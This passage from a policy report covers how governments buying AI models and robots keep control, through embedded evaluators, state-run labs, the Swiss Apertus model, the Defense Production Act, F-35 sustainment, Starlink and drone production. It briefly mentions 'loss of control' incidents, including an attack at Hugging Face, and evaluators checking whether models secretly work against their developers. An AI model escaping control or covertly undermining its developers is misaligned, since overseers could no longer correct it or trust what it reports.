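OpenAI's foundation already appoints the company's directors, which is a stronger power than a golden share. Not For Private Gain reports that state attorneys general secured commitments on safety decisions when OpenAI restructured, and that this is the only area where full nonprofit control survived. The state can act on such commitments even if it buys nothing. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 "loss of control" incidents.

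### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer but for an outside organisation. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to admit such evaluators and give them access similar to an employee's, and on 12 September Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of voluntary commitments. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the other three layers.

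The accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. A company can therefore choose its auditor and agree on what the auditor will examine. Signing is also weak evidence of a company's existing safety work. Two months earlier, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) had given Anthropic its highest overall grade and xAI a failing one. The accord does state that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

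Anthropic went furthest in carrying out its pledge. By 15 October, six METR employees had office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly criticise without revealing what they cover. METR's access excludes model architecture, meaning how the model is built, which is a significant gap in an otherwise generous arrangement.

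OpenAI announced its first four evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their access depends on the task and may include source code, training data and versions of a model saved during training.

| Evaluator | Developer | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
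| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Four months; OpenAI selects the staff it may interview |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | One run, with a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; may not publish results on internal-only models |
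| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Apollo's terms show how a company can keep control without a veto. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so, which warns readers but doesn't give them the facts. Zvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which is probably the first thing a government client would want to know.

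OpenAI has reasons to limit outside investigators' access, since its trade secrets are valuable and every additional person with access to unreleased models is a security risk. But those reasons justify careful vetting and secure rooms more than letting the company choose the interviewees. Limited time is also a problem. After the Hugging Face attack, outside investigators had six days on site and so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The agents' work was often wrong or missing important details.

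Money can also weaken an evaluator's independence. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a laboratory if they have significant other business with it. Goodfire has a similar problem because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion.

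Outside reviewers have nevertheless published unwelcome findings. In May, METR (2026) concluded that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey had too few respondents. But when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account, according to METR (2026). For a client, criticism in that account is therefore stronger evidence than the absence of criticism.

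In a pilot in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states whether redactions removed anything important to its conclusions. A client can ask for the same statement whenever it relies on an evaluator's report. A government with cleared staff can also make its purchase conditional on seeing the redacted passages, require the developer to report any cut in the evaluator's access, and reserve the right to suspend use until a serious finding is resolved. The evaluator still won't take instructions from the client, so the client needs to commission a separate assessment for questions about its own work, such as how the model handles Welsh tax law.

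## What does a client gain and lose by owning the production of AI?

A government with its own AI laboratory could tell the staff to improve a model's Welsh before its programming, keep every version of the model they train, and turn away other customers. But it would have to pay to keep up with private developers, and the best-documented public model is well behind theirs. It would still depend on contracts, because a laboratory needs chips, electricity and often a company to run it.

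### Four kinds of owner

The US Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories. Federal employees run one of them, the National Energy Technology Laboratory, and take instructions from their superiors. The other 16 are government-owned and contractor-operated, which means a university or company runs the laboratory and employs the scientists.

A state can also nationalise an AI developer and keep it as a separate company. The state then appoints the directors, but a ministry that uses the models is still a customer, and the company's contracts with other customers and suppliers normally stay in force. Finally, a large firm such as Google can train models for its own products and direct its researchers as their employer.

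| Control rights | State laboratory with its own staff | Government-owned, contractor-operated | Nationalised company | Firm that trains its own models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide uses, modify, decide on updates | Yes, by instruction | Yes, through the operating contract | Through the directors; a ministry using the model needs a contract | Yes, by instruction |
| Inspect, monitor | Yes | Yes, though the operator's staff know the system best | Through the directors; a ministry needs a contract | Yes |
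| Copy and move | Yes | Yes, if the contract gives the state the weights | The company can; a ministry needs a licence | Yes |
| Stop | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the directors | Yes |
| Keep running | While it has money, chips and staff | While it also has an operator | While it has money, chips and staff | Also depends on its home government |
| Direct the developer's work | Yes, by instruction | Through budgets, grades and renewal | By choosing the directors | Yes, by instruction |

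Owning a model does not guarantee the right to keep it running. Anthropic owned Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, but a US government order forced it to withdraw both.

### The contract inside a national laboratory

Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, is a typical contractor-operated laboratory. The Department of Energy owns it, and UChicago Argonne, LLC, a company belonging to the University of Chicago, runs it and employs the scientists. The government reimburses the company's allowable costs and pays it a fee. Each year the department grades the company on its research and on matters such as safety and security. The grades affect the fee, and good grades can earn the company a longer contract. An official who wants a research team to change direction normally works through the company, by changing the budget or the agreed programme of work. Since the government pays the costs,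 the company gains little by skimping on the work, but it also has little reason to save money.

A government that owns a laboratory and hires a contractor to run it can replace the contractor and keep the laboratory, which no client of OpenAI or Anthropic can do. When a new company took over the nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos in 2018, most of the staff kept their jobs and the equipment stayed where it was. A state that owned an AI laboratory could likewise dismiss an operator that refused an instruction and keep the computers and the model weights. It might lose more of its staff than Los Alamos did, though, because AI researchers can find other employers more easily than weapons physicists.

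The state also has to check what it owns, because operators can often take title to inventions their staff make with public money, while the government keeps a licence to use them. Those rules long predate disputes over model weights, so an operating contract for an AI laboratory should specify who owns the weights and the training data.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, has listed parts of the Department of Energy's purchasing as high-risk since 1990. According to GAO (2024), the department committed $46.3 billion to contracts in fiscal year 2023, about 79% of it to management and operating contracts like Argonne's. GAO concluded that inadequate oversight had left the department vulnerable to fraud, waste and abuse.

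Audits of these contracts can come years late. The Department of Energy's inspector general lists an audit of Argonne's 2021 and 2022 costs alongside audits of other bodies' 2025 accounts. At an AI laboratory, an audit that late would cover models that hardly anyone still used. More auditors would help, but the department has struggled to work out how many it needs. GAO's *Department of Energy* found that the inspector general's estimate of the cost of auditing 23 operating contracts left out related work, such as reviewing the contractors' business systems.

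Quality is harder to check than cost. The department's contractors run "assurance systems" to find and report their own mistakes. GAO's *DOE Contracting* (2026) examined three of these systems at the office responsible for nuclear cleanup, and recommended that the office define what makes such a system effective and set measurable criteria. The department agreed. Cleanup contracts are weak evidence about the quality of research at Argonne, but the owner of an AI laboratory would have the same problem if the operator tested the safety of its own models. ExecutiveGov's *DOE faces challenges in modernization of nuclear security infrastructure* reports that the agency overseeing the weapons laboratories similarly had no comprehensive policy for managing contractors and evaluating their performance.

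In January 2026, the department was also managing 80 large building and equipment projects at contractor-operated sites, estimated to cost up to $65.5 billion. GAO reports that the Secretary of Energy has ordered limits on independent reviews of projects that cost between $300 million and $1 billion. An AI computing cluster could easily fall within that range.

### Apertus, a public model

In September 2025, the Swiss federal universities ETH Zurich and EPFL released a language model called Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). Its larger version has 70 billion weights. The team published the weights, the training code and the means to reconstruct the training data, so outsiders can inspect far more of Apertus than of DeepSeek's R1.

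Training requires roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each word fragment. Apertus learned from 15 trillion fragments, which gives

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

This is close to the more detailed estimate of 6.74 × 10²⁴ in *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025). The main run took about 6 million accelerator-hours, on up to 4,096 of the 10,752 accelerators in the centre's Alps supercomputer. At an assumed rental price of $3 per accelerator-hour, that would cost about $18 million, excluding failed runs, experiments and salaries.

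The team compared Apertus with other models of similar size. OLMo 2 is also fully open, while Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen have public weights but undisclosed training data.

| Score (%) | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (the MMLU test) | 69.6 | 77.9 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
| Coding and mathematics | 54.4 | 56.7 | 74.3 | 74.6 |
| Reasoning and following instructions | 61.8 | 75.1 | 83.8 | 79.4 |
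| Common sense in several languages | 55.3 | 53.0 | 53.8 | 51.5 |

Apertus did best in multilingual coverage, which its developers cared about most. About 40% of its training text was in languages other than English, and the text covered 1,811 languages.

Llama 3.3 has the same number of weights as Apertus, and Meta also trained it on about 15 trillion fragments. The two main training runs must have needed similar amounts of computing, so computing can't explain the 20-point gap in coding and mathematics. Hernández-Cano and colleagues point out that most of the other models had gone through an extra stage of reinforcement learning, which Apertus had not. The Swiss team also excluded websites whose owners had opted out of AI training. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, a national research programme, says in Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (2026) that openness rules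 out some data, which affects a model's general capabilities. A public laboratory that follows stricter rules than its competitors should therefore expect its models to perform worse.

The team released version 1.5 on 24 July 2026. It can process images and audio and has an optional mode for working through a problem before answering. Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the download page for the smaller version, said benchmark results would be published later. Liip, a Zurich company that tested the new version in a chatbot for residents, told Swissinfo that the answers had become more useful but that too many statements still lacked support in the sources. Liip had not yet used Apertus in work for clients.

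The canton of Ticino uses Apertus for a more suitable job, translating the personal documents that its migration office handles in many languages. According to EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*, doing this in-house keeps both the data and the technology under the canton's control. But Ticino has a copy of the model and no say over the laboratory, so its legal position is the same as that of any client that holds a model's weights. Users of version 1.5 must accept a usage policy, and the team advises them to install new weights every six months, because it handles requests to delete personal data through new releases. A canton that kept an old version might continue to use information that somebody had asked the team to remove.

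Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said in October that Switzerland needs its own model because access to foreign AI is not guaranteed. Blick's *Apertus 2.0*, which reports his comment, cites the June suspension as an example. Apertus removes the dependence on a foreign developer, but the team trains it on American chips from Nvidia. In January 2025 the US government announced export rules that would have limited how many advanced chips Switzerland could buy. It withdrew them in May, before companies had to comply.

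For at least part of Singapore's national programme, SEA-LION, AI Singapore adapted Apertus and other existing models to Southeast Asian languages. Teo told Swissinfo that his team chose Apertus because researchers need to know exactly what data went into a model and how its developers trained it. Starting from an existing model saves the cost of the main training run, but Singapore then depends on others to publish the next model.

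### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. It is building a shared AI platform for science from the national laboratories' computers and data. The order describes training "scientific foundation models" and creating AI agents to test hypotheses, according to the American Institute of Physics. The programme is therefore aimed at laboratory research, and an office that needs help with casework would still have to find it elsewhere.

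The order committed no money. In December 2025 the Department of Energy announced the first awards, worth over $320 million. The money came from a tax and spending law and the department's other appropriations, according to insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025). By July 2026 the total announced had grown to more than $5 billion, and over 15 agencies were contributing research awards, data and facilities, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The agencies may have spent some of this money on similar research anyway. GovCIO's *More agencies join Genesis Mission to further AI enabled research* describes the launch of the American Science Cloud, which links models, data and computers across the laboratories.

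Even here the government relies on private developers. In July 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced over $800 million in commitments from partners, including computing credits, cloud services and access to their general-purpose models. The department's *DOE Genesis Mission Launched* (2026) lists partnerships for three new computers, one with the chip maker AMD and two with Nvidia and Oracle's cloud business. The government can direct the laboratories' research, but if scientists build their work on a partner's model, the partner still decides when to retire that model.

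### The gap in money and time

The ETH Board, which oversees the two Swiss universities, allocated CHF 20 million to the Swiss AI Initiative for 2025 to 2028, according to its *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*. The initiative also began with over 10 million accelerator-hours, according to EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative*, worth about $30 million at the rental price assumed above. Apple's $45.8 billion research budget comes to about $125 million a day, roughly twice the two Swiss contributions combined. That budget also covers phones and chips, but even with it Apple turned to Google for help with its models. The Genesis Mission has far more money than Apertus, but OpenAI has promised to buy $250 billion of computing from Microsoft, fifty times the mission's funding.

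Money affects how quickly a laboratory can learn. Working at the speed of the first Apertus run, the whole of Alps could do about 16 times that run's training in a year, but only if Switzerland's other scientists didn't use it. Nvidia has announced 100,000 accelerators for Solstice, one of the new American machines. Even if they were no faster than those in Alps, they could do that year's work in about six weeks. A developer with a cluster of that size can test many ideas in the time a public laboratory takes to test one.

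Federico Magnolfi, who works for a Swiss company that uses Apertus, told Swissinfo that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. This is one practitioner's estimate, but Schlag, one of the developers, also says in CSCS (2026) that "Apertus is not about competing with frontier models". Version 2.0 is in training and due in 2027, and will be the largest model that the Swiss infrastructure can train.

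How much a two-year delay harms a client depends on the client's work. A newer model does not make Ticino's translations any worse, but a team that defends a power grid is worse off, because attackers may already be using the newer model.

### Taking control without ownership

A government can also acquire some control rights by law, without taking ownership of the developer. The US Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, lets the President direct private industry for national defence. As of February 2026, it was due to expire in September. Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes the Act's powers in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*.

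Under the priority power, the government can require a company to fill government orders before anyone else's. If Anthropic's servers were overloaded, the Pentagon's requests would go first. Agencies use this power regularly, including for software, and nobody in the dispute with Anthropic questioned it. The Act also lets the President make a company accept a contract, and lets him allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defence. The government rationed copper and aluminium this way during the Korean War and redirected medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic, but the limits of these broader powers are largely untested.

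Hegseth's threat of 24 February 2026 probably referred to the broader powers. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reports that officials spoke of using Anthropic's software even if the company did not agree. They might have wanted to use Claude without the two contractual limits or to have Anthropic retrain it. An expert quoted by Courthouse News said either would be unprecedented, because no government had used the Act to dictate a company's terms of service or to make a company produce something it considered unsafe.

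Rozenshtein thinks both sides had a reasonable case on the contractual limits. The government could argue that it wanted the same model with the same weights on different terms, and that the allocation power lets the President set the conditions. Anthropic could answer that the limits are part of its service, and that it doesn't sell Claude without them to anyone. The regulations normally let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who refuses its regular terms of sale, but the Commerce Department can direct otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power gives the government a somewhat stronger case.

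Forced retraining would be harder to justify, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could point out that the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. But a federal magistrate judge refused to make Apple help unlock an iPhone when the FBI relied on an older and vaguer law. Anthropic might also argue that its training choices are expression protected by the First Amendment, a question the courts have not settled.

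The Pentagon would have gained less by winning than the threat suggested, because Anthropic had no practical way to enforce its limits on Claude Gov, and the model's trained refusals would have stayed in place. An order to keep supplying new versions might have been worth more. According to Lawfare, the administration apparently dropped the idea within days and designated Anthropic a supply chain risk instead.

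The threat of an order under the Act may have been useful by itself. Ignoring such an order can be a crime, so a developer would probably comply under protest and go straight to court, and some developers would rather concede than take that risk. A foreign client can't make the same threat, because a British ministry, for example, cannot use British law to make an American company put its requests first.

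### Should there be one state-led project?

Some people expect governments to go much further and bring a country's leading AI work into a single project. *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* summarises the argument of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He expects that enormous growth in computing, together with better methods, will produce AGI, and that AGI will become essential to military competition. The American national security establishment would then take over the research and the main data centres, much as it ran the programme that built the atomic bomb.

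An important weakness of the comparison with the bomb is that no private company was trying to build one in 1942, so the government had to start the work itself. AI developers already have customers, investors and strong reasons to hurry, and the state can buy the military benefits from them. The Pentagon's experience with Anthropic supports Aschenbrenner's case because it shows that a state may not get a model on the terms it wants, but the Pentagon found another supplier within hours.

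Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* considers what would change if Western governments merged the leading projects. The merged project would have no Western competitor, so its managers would feel less pressure to rush safety tests. But China might speed up in response, and competition sometimes pushes companies to become safer. Regulation might slow the race even without a merger.

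A single project might be easier to protect from spies because it would have fewer networks and buildings. The strongest counterargument is that it would also be a more valuable target. Foreign governments could take the merger as a sign that the technology was decisive and try much harder to steal the weights, and one successful theft would give them everything.

The strongest argument against a merger is that it would concentrate political power. *Should there be just one western AGI project?* concludes, with great uncertainty, that centralisation is probably harmful on balance for this reason. Whoever controlled the project would have far more capable models than anyone else in the West. An agency that disliked the project's terms would have no other supplier, and a researcher who objected to an order would have no similar employer to move to. Supporters can reply that a few private companies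 already hold a great deal of power with little public control, and that a legislature could divide authority over a state project among several bodies. Dividing authority would help only if the legislature did it before the project became powerful enough to resist.

A merged project might also be badly run. Among several competing companies, at least one will probably be better managed than a single national project would be, and comparing their results shows which methods work. Supporters can answer that a merger would pool more computing than any one company owns. But Apertus and Llama scored very differently despite being trained with similar amounts of computing, so the extra computing may not be enough to produce a better model.

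A government could instead leave the developers private, regulate them closely and encourage investors from many countries to buy shares. More countries would then have a stake in the profits, but the shares, like Microsoft's in OpenAI, might give them little control over the developers' work.

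## What changes when the purchase is robots?

A client that buys a robot takes possession of it, so the maker can't cut off its use as easily as a host can cut off access to a model. But the client still needs software, spare parts, repair workers, replacements for lost machines, and often a data link. Different companies and governments may control each of these.

| If this supply stops | What the client loses | How soon |
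|---|---|---|
| Data link | Remote control of every machine that needs the link | At once |
| Software and data updates | Fixes, and information about new threats or surroundings | Over weeks or months |
| Parts and repair | The machines that break down | As they break |
| New machines | The size of the fleet | As losses add up |

The biggest difference between robots and software is how buyers replace them. A ministry that holds a model's weights can start another copy in minutes, but an army that loses a drone needs a supplier to provide another.

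### The F-35

The F-35 fighter has a pilot, but like a robot, it depends on software and outside support, and its problems are unusually well documented. The American company Lockheed Martin makes it, and twenty countries have joined the programme.

In early 2025 a rumour spread that the United States could remotely disable other countries' F-35s. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that two allies were publicly reconsidering their fighter purchases at the time. The Pentagon office that runs the programme replied, "There is no kill switch", according to Lockheed Martin's *There Is No Kill Switch Pentagon Denies F35 Rumours*. Switzerland's defence ministry also said that nobody could block its jets remotely and that it needed no consent to use them for defence, according to Fliegerfaust's *Who controls a fighter that wins by sharing information*. Both the seller and the buyer have reasons to defend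 the jet, but nobody has published evidence of such a switch.

The United States has slower ways to weaken a foreign fleet. National Security Journal lists three: spare parts, mission data files, and a logistics network called ODIN. The jet's computers use the mission data files to identify radars and other threats. Old files still work, but the computers may not identify a radar that an enemy introduced last month. ODIN is replacing an older network, ALIS, which The Aviationist's *The F-35 ‘Kill Switch’* (2025) describes as handling maintenance, supply and technical data for the whole fleet.

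A spokesman for Hensoldt, a German arms company that also supplies the rival Eurofighter, suggested that Washington could ground foreign F-35s by blocking software updates, according to The Defense Post. This probably overstates how quickly the jets would be grounded, since a working jet should not need an update to take off. A client without American support would more likely lose its jets gradually as parts ran out. The United States can also refuse to deliver jets. It expelled Turkey from the programme in 2019 for buying Russian air defences, and the jets built for Turkey stayed in America.

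The US military depends on its contractors too. The War Zone's *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* notes that Lockheed Martin and the engine maker, Pratt & Whitney, have kept key data rights. Maintainers at one base told government auditors that they lacked the technical information to understand the aircraft fully. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, they often relied on contractor staff for jobs they would otherwise have been qualified to do.

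GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) found that American F-35s could perform at least one of their missions 67% of the time in fiscal year 2021, but 44% in 2025. They could perform all their missions 25% of the time, equivalent to having 200 fully working jets in a fleet of about 800. The Pentagon has paid its contractor hundreds of millions of dollars in incentives since 2020 to improve readiness, but it set some of the thresholds for earning them below what the services needed.

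A new $13.7 billion plan is meant to improve readiness by 2030. More than half of it is for spare parts and materials, and $3.1 billion is for the military's own repair depots, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report*. But Breaking Defense reports that the plan doesn't give the military the technical data it would need to maintain the jet independently. Even with that data, the military would need companies that can make the parts, and GAO found that suppliers of some important parts are already short of capacity.

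### The right to repair

Other equipment has similar problems. In July 2026 the Marine Corps' second-in-command wrote that contractors' limits on repair data were causing "significant" issues, according to Roll Call's *Contractor curbs on repair data causing Marines ‘significant’ issues* (2026). A month earlier, the House Armed Services Committee had adopted an amendment to give the Pentagon government-purpose rights by default in technical data and software delivered under future contracts, which would let it hire another company to make repairs. A contractor that wanted tighter protection would have to list each item and provide evidence that private money had paid for it.

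Mike Rogers, the committee's chairman, objected that companies would avoid the Pentagon or charge it more, according to Federal News Network's *HASC advances right to repair proposal, industry pushes back* (2026). Representative Sara Jacobs replied that the Pentagon would pay a fair price for the data, and that GAO had looked for cases of the government compromising a contractor's intellectual property and found none. Rogers is probably right that prices would rise, but the Pentagon already pays for weak repair rights through long support contracts. Fox News cites GAO reviews that found such arrangements far more expensive than in-house maintenance.

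The Senate committee's version has a similar default, but its wording covers "noncommercial products", according to Defense Daily, so a four-legged robot that the maker also sells to factories might fall outside it. Repair data would also be of limited use when the fault is in the robot's AI, because the drawings a depot uses to replace a motor can't correct a model that misclassifies puddles as holes.

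The House passed its defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version a week earlier over the war in Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Negotiators had removed most of the repair provisions from the previous year's bill. House Armed Services Committee chair Rogers doubted that major repair reforms would survive this time either (Defense Daily, *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*). Congress was still negotiating the final text in late November.

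### A data link that belongs to someone else

Ukraine's drone crews share video and receive orders through Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Some larger drones and uncrewed boats also carry a Starlink terminal, so their operators can lose contact with them if the service stops.

Musk has confirmed that in September 2022 he refused a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink coverage to Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, where Ukraine wanted to attack Russian ships with uncrewed boats. In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had taken steps to limit Ukraine's use of Starlink for controlling drones. A software failure interrupted the service worldwide for about two and a half hours on 24 July 2025, and the commander of Ukraine's drone forces said it was down along the entire front. In February 2026 SpaceX and Ukraine's defence ministry together restricted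 the service to registered terminals to cut off those that Russian troops were using.

Other episodes are disputed. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Musk that Musk had switched off coverage near Crimea during the attack, but later accepted Musk's account that there had been no coverage there to switch off. In July 2025 Reuters, citing three people familiar with the order, reported that Musk had cut coverage during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in the Kherson region in 2022. SpaceX called the reporting inaccurate. Musk also denied an earlier Reuters report that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink to press Ukraine for a minerals deal.

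The confirmed episodes alone show that SpaceX can decide where its link works, for which purposes and for which terminals. Ukraine owned its boats in September 2022 but couldn't use them where it wanted. A backup link helps only if the machines can already use it, so a client needs to make sure they can before buying them.

### Remote access to commercial robots

Some commercial robots can be accessed remotely in ways the buyer may not know about. In March 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported that the Go1, a four-legged robot from the Chinese company Unitree, connected to an undocumented remote-access service whenever it was online. Anyone with the service's key could find connected robots and view their cameras, and could take control of a robot whose owner had not changed the default password. Unitree said that hackers had illegally obtained the key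 to the service, which belonged to another company, and that Unitree had since disabled the service.

Later that year, Víctor Mayoral-Vilches of the security company Alias Robotics and colleagues found that Unitree's G1 humanoid sent data from its sensors and systems to outside servers every five minutes without notifying the owner. These findings cover particular models and software versions. They are good evidence of hidden access and data flows but do not establish that Unitree or the Chinese government used either to spy on anyone.

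Remote access can also be an advertised feature. The company 1X sells a home humanoid, NEO, which its staff can operate remotely when the robot can't do a chore by itself. 1X says they connect only with the owner's permission. A ministry that bought such a robot for a records office would have to decide whether to let the company's staff see inside the room.

Before ordering a fleet, a client can disconnect one robot from the internet for a week and see what still works. Keeping the robots offline protects data, but it also stops remote help and automatic security updates, so the client needs another way to install those updates.

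### Buying drones or owning the factory

A client that depends on others for parts and replacements might consider making its own machines. The US government began making muskets at its own armoury in Springfield, Massachusetts, in the 1790s. Under the Arsenal Act, the Army must still use government factories where this is economical. Private companies took over most weapons production in the twentieth century, and the Springfield armoury closed in 1968. The Army still has 23 depots, arsenals and ammunition plants, according to *Army accelerates sweeping transformation across the organic industrial base* (Gully, 2026).

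In October 2025 the Army announced SkyFoundry, a plan to make small, cheap drones at these sites. General James Mingus, its vice chief of staff, promised 10,000 drones a month within a year, DefenseScoop reports. A bill in Congress proposed a government-run plant in Texas that could eventually make a million drones a year, according to DroneLife (2025).

Under the Army's plan, Rock Island Arsenal in Illinois would print the drone bodies, Tobyhanna Army Depot in Pennsylvania would make motors and electronics, and Red River Army Depot in Texas would make batteries and assemble the drones. According to *Army's big drone ambition runs into the hard part* (Defense News, 2025), the Army expected to spend about $197 million to reach production of 10,000 drones a month, then $150 million a year for three years. Lieutenant General Christopher Mohan, who led the effort, insisted that the Army "own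 the tech data" so that its sites could share designs.

Rock Island's commander complained that the Army could not yet say which type of drone it wanted. Under the economic theory of ownership, this uncertainty favours owning the factory, while rapid changes in drone design favour buying from private suppliers. Nadia Schadlow made a similar case against the bill in *Commercial Innovation, Not Government Production, Will Win Drone War*, warning it could weaken the private drone industry.

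By March 2026 the Army had changed its description of the plan. Rich Martin, supply chain director at Army Materiel Command, called SkyFoundry "100 percent a commercial partnership" and said the Army could not make drones on that scale alone, according to Defense Daily's *Army’s SkyFoundry Plan To Build Own Cheap Drones Has ‘Evolved’*. Defense Daily's *Army Rapidly Boosting UAS Component Production At Tobyhanna* reports that later that year the Army shifted its focus from whole drones to components. Tobyhanna opened a motor production line on 30 June and aims to make more than 500,000 motors. If that is a yearly figure, it would be enough for 125,000 four-motor drones, slightly more than the original target. But private companies would have to build most of the drones.

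Private companies are also moving into the Army's sites. Under an August 2026 agreement, the drone company Darkhive can lease space at Tobyhanna and use the depot's equipment, according to Grant's (2026) *Tobyhanna Army Depot enters first-of-its-kind arrangement for rapid sUAS component production*. The Army keeps the buildings and production lines, but it may still depend on its partners for designs. It also needs materials from outside suppliers. One of them, Vulcan Elements, was still building its main factory when it won the contract for SkyFoundry's motor magnets, according to Geekweek's *Armia USA buduje armię milionów dronów. Już kupiła do tego potężne magnesy*.

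In November 2026, a month after Mingus's deadline, the Army was looking for companies that could build 400 attack drones by March 2027, as Defense Daily's *Army Launches Manufacturing Rodeo With sUAS Focus* reports. This tested how quickly industry could build them and didn't measure what the Army's own sites could produce, but it shows how far the Army had moved from its plan to build whole drones itself.

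The defence company Anduril owns its new drone factory in Ohio, a $1 billion campus called Arsenal-1. It chose a business-jet engine for its Fury combat drone because the engine already had reliable suppliers and maintenance (Stone, 2026, *High-speed combat drone production starts at new US Anduril plant in days*). The Pentagon may get drones sooner this way, but it has to negotiate with Anduril if it wants different ones.

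Ukraine relies mostly on private companies too, but on hundreds of them. Officials say these companies made about two million drones in 2024. The state owns some designs and licenses them to several manufacturers. In November 2025 it announced that three companies had begun producing Octopus, a drone that intercepts other drones, and that eleven more were preparing to. Britain also agreed to make Octopus for Ukraine.

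With this arrangement, Ukraine can replace a factory that fails or that Russia bombs, because other companies have the same design. A British factory is safer from Russian missiles, but the British government can control what leaves it. Ukraine's weak point is components. Many come from China, which has restricted exports of some drone parts since 2023.

### A fleet that loses a tenth of its machines each month

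Ukraine needs this much production because it loses so many drones. In May 2023 the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 a month, as many as SkyFoundry originally planned to make.

Suppose a client owns 1,000 robots, and every month it loses 10% of those it has left. After *t* months without deliveries, it has

1,000 × 0.9ᵗ

robots. The table compares this with two other cases. In one, the client has the parts and technical data to repair 40% of the robots it would otherwise lose. In the other, it repairs none but receives 40 new ones each month.

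| Months | No repairs or deliveries | 40% of losses repaired | 40 new robots a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 6 | 531 | 690 | 719 |
| 12 | 282 | 476 | 569 |
| 24 | 80 | 227 | 448 |

Without repairs or deliveries, the client has fewer than half its robots left after seven months. If the remaining robots have to do the same total work, losses may stay at 100 a month, and the fleet would be gone in ten months.

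Starting a factory after the supply stops would probably be too late. Mohan expected the machinery for SkyFoundry's motors to arrive about eight months after the Army ordered it. By then the client would have 430 robots left, and the factory would not have made any.

The client could store spare robots instead. To keep 1,000 in service for a year without deliveries, it would need 1,200 spares, which might be out of date before it used them.

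With regular deliveries, the fleet stops shrinking when deliveries match losses. If *r* new robots arrive each month, this happens at 10*r* robots, or 400 in the last column. A client that started with 10,000 robots and received the same 40 a month would also end up with 400.

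## Who answers for the system when control is divided?

The client usually has to answer for a harmful decision, even when the error came from a supplier's model. The client made the decision in its own name, and the person harmed has no contract with anyone else. But the client often knows less than its suppliers about how the system fails, and the supplier that could have prevented the failure may not know what the client uses the system for.

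### One wrong decision

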